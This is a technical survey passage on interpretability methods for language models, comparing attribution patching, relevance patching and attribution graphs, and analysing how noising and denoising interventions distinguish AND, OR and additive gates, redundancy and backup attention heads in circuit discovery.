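Activation patching measures the influence of an internal component directly. It runs the model on an original prompt, replaces the component's activation n with its value n′ from a second prompt, and records the change in some measure L of the output:

effect = L(original run with n replaced by n′) − L(original run)

Every component needs its own run, so this is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass:

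estimate = (n′ − n)·∂L/∂n

Attribution patching applies gradient × input to a model's internal activations, with a second prompt as the reference. Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same formula but replaces the gradient with the factor that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna". They paired each prompt with a second one in which the two names change places, and used 100 pairs and eight models. For both attribution patching and RelP, they computed the correlation between the method's estimates and the results of activation patching. The table gives attribution patching first and RelP second.

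| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.979, 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.671, 0.884 | 0.961, 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.461, 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.728, 0.898 | 0.981, 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.695, 0.874 | 0.879, 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.684, 0.922 | 0.933, 0.965 |
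| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.230, 0.549 | 0.395, 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.942, 0.956 |

The MLP outputs come from the layers of ordinary units between attention layers, and the residual stream is the running sum to which all layers add their outputs. RelP improved the estimates for both in every model, with the largest gain, from 0.006 to 0.956, for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large.

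On attention outputs, RelP's gain over attribution patching was 0.032 or less in five models, and attribution patching was slightly better in GPT-2 Small. This may be because the experiment used none of the special rules for attention. RelP's estimates were also much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where no correlation exceeded 0.622.

These results give little evidence about how to divide a sum. RelP used LRP-0 in all linear layers, so in a plain ReLU network it would give the same estimates as attribution patching. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated layers, so their improvement can only come from the rules for normalisation and smooth activations. Correlation also ignores scale, so a rule that halved every effect would get the same score.

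Arora and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they used RelP to score connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers. In their results for Llama 3.1, RelP and attribution patching tie on average, both at 0.08 on a measure of distance from the full model, although they describe RelP as the best method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

### Correcting the gradient instead

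Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the true gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a change δ in an activation, the estimate becomes

g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. One additional backward pass is enough to compute the new term. For the product 20X², this gives exactly −180 when X falls to 0 and −100 when it falls to 2, so it handles both cases in the earlier table.

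The researchers measured the average error on the five most influential attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the names task in Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 19.8 to 8.4 percent, and dividing the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5 percent. A single correction can overshoot when the change is large. In Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 percent, while using five steps lowered the error to 18.0 percent. On factual questions, errors often stayed above 40 percent even with five steps.

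This correction requires a smooth function. A plain ReLU network has second derivatives of zero at almost every input, so the additional term would be zero, and crossing a border between linear regions would cause the same error as before.

Zhang and Wang did not test RelP, but they tested GIM, which did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is probably partly because GIM estimates the effect of changing several alternatives together, while the test replaced one head at a time. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where many connections change together, Edin and colleagues reported an average score of 2.13 for GIM and 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients. The two were about equal on the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the signs of the scores.

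### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's internal parts that accounts for a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with their averages and measuring what fraction of the behaviour remains, which they call the circuit's faithfulness. They also replace the activations inside the circuit instead, which should remove most of the behaviour.

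Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They traced features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. Roughly 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, compared with only half for about 1,500 neurons.

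Arora and colleagues used RelP to find about 200 neurons that accounted for almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. They used each neuron's value immediately after the activation function, before the layer's last weight matrix mixes the neurons together. Earlier work had used the mixed outputs, and switching to the unmixed values alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

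They also scored the connections between neurons. The flow from neuron j to neuron k is the fraction of k's activation that comes from j, multiplied by k's relevance. This is sⱼₖRₖ from the first section, but with signed shares. Counting only direct effects, by blocking paths through the MLP layers in between, worked best. With this method, about 100,000 connections among 1,000 candidate neurons preserved over 80 percent of the behaviour.

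The method selected 257 neurons for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But changing the general "state" group never changed the model's top answer, so a high score and a fitting description do not guarantee a large effect.

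The choice of backward method matters less for the strongest neurons than for the rest. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and found that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both methods.

By contrast, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found little overlap between the two methods across six tasks and five models. They kept the units that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of the examples. The number of units selected by both methods, divided by the number selected by either, was 0.16 for neurons and 0.23 for whole heads and MLP layers. If two sets of 50 neurons shared 44, this ratio would be 0.79. Two different tasks traced with integrated gradients overlapped more (0.56) than one task traced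 with both methods.

Li and Subramani also tested whether circuits recur across a task's examples and are specific to that task. For attention heads and MLP layers, a median of 78 percent of an example's RelP circuit recurred, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits of neurons were far more specific to their task, but only 4.5 percent of an example's circuit recurred, so a list of important neurons that is right for one prompt can miss most of what the model uses on the next.

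### Attribution graphs

Arora and colleagues based their Dallas example on earlier work at Anthropic that traces features instead of neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained separately to reproduce those layers' outputs using features that are rarely active. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the resulting model predicted the same next word as the original in half of the cases tested. For each prompt studied, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms so that the activations and outputs exactly match the original model's, and they freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors.

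Every active feature then becomes a node in a graph. The edge from feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total weight of all linear paths from s to t. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, so they are the same signed contributions that LRP-0 divides by.

When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer. "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

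These graphs can have millions of edges, so a pruning step keeps the most influential parts. To compute influence, it takes the absolute value of each edge and divides by the total for all edges into the same node. The influence of a feature is then the sum, over the features it feeds, of its share of each one's influence. This is the relevance recursion from the first section with a particular split rule:

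sₛₜ = |Aₛₜ| / Σᵢ|Aᵢₜ|

Under an absolute-value split, a feature with incoming edges of 5 and −2 passes 71 percent of its influence to the first source and 29 percent to the second. Bach and colleagues gave this split as an example of misleading scores, but it does less harm in pruning, because an inhibiting feature may be important enough to keep and its edge in the graph still has a negative sign. Absolute values also keep the shares between 0 and 1, whereas signed shares for edges of 10 and −9.9 would be 100 and −99.

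The influence score does not distinguish support from inhibition, so it treats a feature that inhibits the answer the same way as one that supports the answer by inhibiting an inhibitor. An inhibitor that is switched off completely has no node, so a graph of OR circuit A with both inputs on would contain no path from the inputs to the output.

This rule doesn't distinguish between sources that are alternatives and sources that are jointly required. Suppose two edges, each with a value of 3, lead into a feature. Each source gets half of the influence whether the feature needs a total of 2 to become active, so that either source is enough, or a total of 5, so that both are necessary. With ten equal alternatives, each would get a tenth, so pruning could drop features from a redundant group while keeping a single source that contributes less than the group as a whole.

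### Rules for any architecture

Most LRP software needs new code for each type of model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead attach rules to the basic operations that deep learning libraries use to build every network, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their method, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 types of operation. These rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound, including Mamba, a language model that does not use attention.

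The main difficulty is that libraries store only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b with respect to each term is 1, so the library discards a and b, but a split rule needs their values. DynamicLRP postpones the split and goes further back through the network until it reaches stored activations, then recomputes a and b from them and completes the split.

In tests on questions about a passage, the highest-scored word was inside the correct answer 93.7 percent of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1 percent for Flan-T5-large. This measures localisation and gives little information about which other words the models needed to find the answer. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a test that removed image patches. Lee and Millan Arias had set up DynamicLRP to follow AttnLRP's rules closely, so the tie mainly shows that the general software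 works.

Even a method that has a split rule for every operation in a language model could have used different rules. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values, so in a chain of additions the scores depend on which terms are added first. Suppose the terms 5, −4 and 1 add up to 2, and the relevance to divide is 2. The term 1 gets a score of 1 if 5 and −4 are added first, but only 0.15 if −4 and 1 are added first.

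| Order of addition | Score of 5 | Score of −4 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 − 4) + 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 5 + (−4 + 1) | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Signed proportional shares give 5, −4 and 1 in either order. The difference matters in transformers because the residual stream is a long chain of additions. Attribution graphs also use absolute values, but they avoid this problem by collecting all the edges into a feature before dividing its influence.

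## Can interventions tell joint requirements from alternatives?

AND and OR can give both of their inputs the same attribution score, so the score alone can't show whether both inputs were required or either one was enough. Activation patching can often separate the two cases, but only if researchers patch in both directions.

### Noising and denoising

Patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments:

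- **Noising** runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one component's activation with its corrupted value. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary.
- **Denoising** runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean activation. If the behaviour returns, that component was sufficient to restore it.

Suppose both inputs of a gate are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising one input removes it while the other is on, and denoising one input adds it while the other is off. For both AND and OR, noising therefore produces the removal effect from the second section, and denoising produces the addition effect.

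| Gate | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1 |
| Sum, x₁ + x₂ | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

Noising identifies both inputs of an AND, because corrupting either one breaks the output. Denoising identifies neither, because restoring one input leaves the other corrupted. With an OR, noising identifies neither input, because the remaining clean input preserves the output, while denoising identifies both, because restoring either one restores the output.

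The difference between the two effects is the inputs' joint effect, which distinguishes the gates. Averaging the two effects gives each input's Shapley value but loses this information.

In a transformer, the rest of the model takes the place of the second input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus its interaction with everything that bypasses it.

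The two experiments also give different results for chains of components. In a made-up example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". Noising identifies the two words, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains what the others contributed.

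### AND, OR and ADDER gates in a circuit

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this asymmetry to analyse methods that search for circuits. It treats the connections into a component as an AND, OR or ADDER gate. In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own contribution.

The paper's first corollary follows from the table above. Noising recovers every connection of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, and denoising recovers every connection of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates.

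The second corollary is that faithfulness and completeness require different connections. A circuit should be complete as well as faithful, meaning that it contains every important route and that removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness has all AND and ADDER connections but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness has all OR and ADDER connections but only one from each AND gate.

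For example, let the output be (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), with all four senders on, so the full model outputs 2.

| Connections in the circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is perfectly faithful but omits the alternative route through A₄. A search that optimizes for faithfulness and small size will select the first circuit over the full one.

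### What the search methods recover

The analysis covers three kinds of search. Greedy search tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. Its main example, ACDC from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output and works backward. Linear estimation applies attribution patching to connections, as in edge attribution patching (EAP). The third kind, used in Edge Pruning, learns a mask that switches connections on or off, with a penalty for keeping too many.

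| Method | Noising: AND | Noising: OR | Denoising: AND | Denoising: OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | All | One | One | All |
| Linear estimation | All | None | None | All |
| Learned masks | All | One | One | All |

All three methods recover ADDER gates in both directions. The entries for OR under noising differ because the methods treat the other connections differently during a test. Greedy search removes the first OR input because it seems unimportant, and the second then becomes necessary. Linear estimation assesses each input with the other in place, so both seem unimportant. A learned mask drops redundant inputs to save space but keeps one, since losing both would change the output.

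Greedy search and learned masks can find faithful circuits but not complete ones with noising, and complete circuits but not faithful ones with denoising. Linear estimation finds neither kind with either method.

The researchers checked the table on a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads feed a ReLU unit. Their OR gate was 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the heads' outputs, so it was circuit A from the second section. Under noising, EAP found neither input, while ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one. Which input they found depended on the search order for ACDC and on the mask's starting values for Edge Pruning.

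### Sorting connections into gates

The proposed remedy is to run the same search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Connections found only by noising are classed as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. This roughly doubles the computation, whereas testing every combination of connections would quickly become impossible.

In the paper's table, this sorting is exact only for linear estimation. Greedy search and learned masks also find one AND connection under denoising and one OR connection under noising. Those connections appear in both circuits, so the procedure labels them ADDER.

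The experiments tested GPT-2 small on three tasks: the names task from the previous section, choosing a later year, and making a reflexive pronoun agree with its subject. On the names task, the researchers removed one or two connections into the same component and repeated this 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the labels, though some labels could still be wrong.

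They then compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections found by noising alone with combined circuits of the same size, found using both directions. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more, so the combined circuits were more complete. The gap was largest for EAP, which finds no OR connections under noising. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful for ACDC and Edge Pruning, but for EAP the combined circuits were clearly more faithful.

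Combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the names task, two noising circuits differed from each other by more connections than two combined circuits did, on average by 127 more for ACDC, 14.5 more for EAP and 509.5 more for Edge Pruning. The researchers attribute this to the arbitrary selection among OR inputs under noising. For Edge Pruning, however, the combined method averages two masks, which could reduce random variation even without any OR gates.

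The proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR connections, and Edge Pruning also found few AND connections. Edge Pruning evaluates each connection separately, so an AND gate with a total effect of 0.8 and two inputs counts as two connections with effects of 0.4 each. These counts therefore don't measure how common each gate is in GPT-2. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output with every method.

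On the names task, AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, one induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and a head that looks at the previous word. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, which suggests that these heads back each other up. ADDER gates often combined early and late layers.

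### Where the gates mislead

The proofs assume that each gate connects directly to the output. In (a AND b) OR c, the AND gate reaches the output only through the OR gate. If all three inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, corrupting a alone has no effect because c is still on, and restoring a alone has no effect because b is still off. The same is true of b, so neither intervention detects either input.

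Measuring the effect on the AND unit instead of the final output would find them. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends keeping some such local effects. In a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, one important feature had no incoming connections. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the target, a chain appeared, from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

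Some units also fit none of the three gates. The second section's circuit ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2) outputs 1 when at least two of three inputs are on. Corrupting one input leaves two on, and restoring one turns on only one, so neither experiment changes the output. A greedy search, however, would discard the first input it tested, keep the other two in both directions, and label them ADDER.

Real components also have graded effects. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and measured how much later parts of the model made up for the loss. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. Suppose corrupting a component lowers performance by 0.3 and restoring it raises performance by 1. The procedure labels the component ADDER with a threshold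 of 0.2 but OR with a threshold of 0.5.

Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than backup. Removing a head often shrinks the activations, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 percent of the compensation. Rescaling can therefore make a component look like one input of an OR.

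Mismatched thresholds cause errors too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was too small, it left out ADDER connections, which the procedure then labelled AND. When it was too large, the procedure labelled ADDER connections OR. The researchers therefore give both circuits the same number of connections, but this choice assumes that the model has about as many AND connections as OR connections.

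The result also depends on the choice of prompts. If both inputs of the AND unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) fall only from 1 to 0.9 in the corrupted run, noising or denoising either input changes the output by 0.1, and the unit looks like an ADDER. The same happens whenever all the runs stay within one linear region.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the names task, where the corrupted prompts contained three different names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

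On that task, the two effects could differ greatly. One name mover head, which copies the correct name to the output, had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575, but a noising effect of only 0.294. Heads that detect the repeated name had denoising effects near zero, because they are useful only when other heads are also active.

The sign of the difference still doesn't show which components are alternatives to each other. Four backup heads had negative interactions with the rest of the model, which would suggest that they duplicate the name movers, but removing the name movers changed the effects of three of the four by at most 0.02. To find out which heads can replace each other, researchers have to remove them together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examined all 45 pairs among ten heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads, which both help detect the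 repeated name, were the most interchangeable. Induction heads and the heads that suppress the repeated name depended most on each other.

### One backward pass or two

A backward pass at the clean input has the same limitation as noising. It estimates the effect of small changes from the clean state, and these do not change the output of a satisfied OR. The table shows the gradient with respect to one input when both inputs are on and when both are at the reference value of zero.

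| Function | Gradient at (1, 1) | Gradient at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR, circuit A | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Output that ignores the input | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1), an OR has the same gradient as a function that ignores its inputs, and an AND has the same gradient as a sum. No rule for dividing relevance can distinguish the functions in either pair from this gradient alone. Adding a second pass at the reference distinguishes all four functions.

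EAP can run both passes, using gradients from the clean run for one estimate and from the corrupted run for the other. The combined version in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* adds the two estimates. For these gates, the sum is 1 for AND, 1 for OR and 2 for ADDER, so it finds every connection but doesn't distinguish AND from OR, which requires keeping the estimates separate. DeepLIFT loses the distinction in a similar way, by combining activations from the actual input and the reference into one score.

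The second pass can still fail at a border between linear regions. In OR circuit B, the input (0, 0) puts the first hidden unit exactly at its threshold. If the software sets the slope there to 0, both passes miss the inputs. A reference slightly above zero avoids this. The two-of-three circuit has a gradient of zero at both ends, so a second pass doesn't help.

### Overdetermination and preemption

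The same problem arises in the philosophy of causation. On David Lewis's counterfactual account, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a satisfied OR is an example of it.

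Mueller argues that interpretability research inherited this weakness from the counterfactual test, and recommends intervening in both directions. One objection is that networks are continuous, so each cause should have at least a partial effect. Mueller replies that researchers usually apply a threshold at the end, which discards small effects. But Mueller also notes that causes in networks often have effects that add up instead of being truly redundant, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

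Preemption is a harder case. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Backup heads likewise do little until another head fails. A small circuit has the same structure, with a primary unit p = x, a backup q = ReLU(x − p) and an output of p + q. The input x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Unit | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Noising effect after p is removed |
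|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | – |
| q | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Denoising finds the primary unit p but not the backup q. It restores q's clean activation, which is zero because p keeps q off in the clean run. Gradient estimates at both inputs also give q a score of zero, because its activation is the same in both runs.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model. Their method therefore measures each component's removal effect before and after removing a chosen set of primary components, and ranks components by how much that effect grows.

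They tested their method on the names task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name movers lowers the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensate. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5 percent of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 40 percent, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

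A backward pass can also provide this information. Gong and colleagues applied a gradient method before and after the removal and compared the results, and the method reached 93.8 percent. The earlier failure therefore came mostly from the state in which researchers took the gradient.

Adding the eight highest-ranked heads also made the circuit more complete. The researchers removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much each lost. The added heads reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while the circuit that earlier researchers had documented by hand had a gap of 0.30. The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of compensation in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to choose the primary components first.

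Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for telling living from non-living things, then repeated the search on the rest of the model. In four models, the second search found almost nothing, though it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

Other evidence suggests that a behaviour can have more than one complete circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the names task, penalising overlap between them. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared 96. Each solved the task perfectly on its own, as two inputs of an OR gate would. But removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46 percent, even though most of the other was still in place, which would not happen if the two were independent alternatives.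 The shared connections may be a joint requirement, or the remaining connections may interfere once one circuit is gone, and neither possibility fits a single OR gate.
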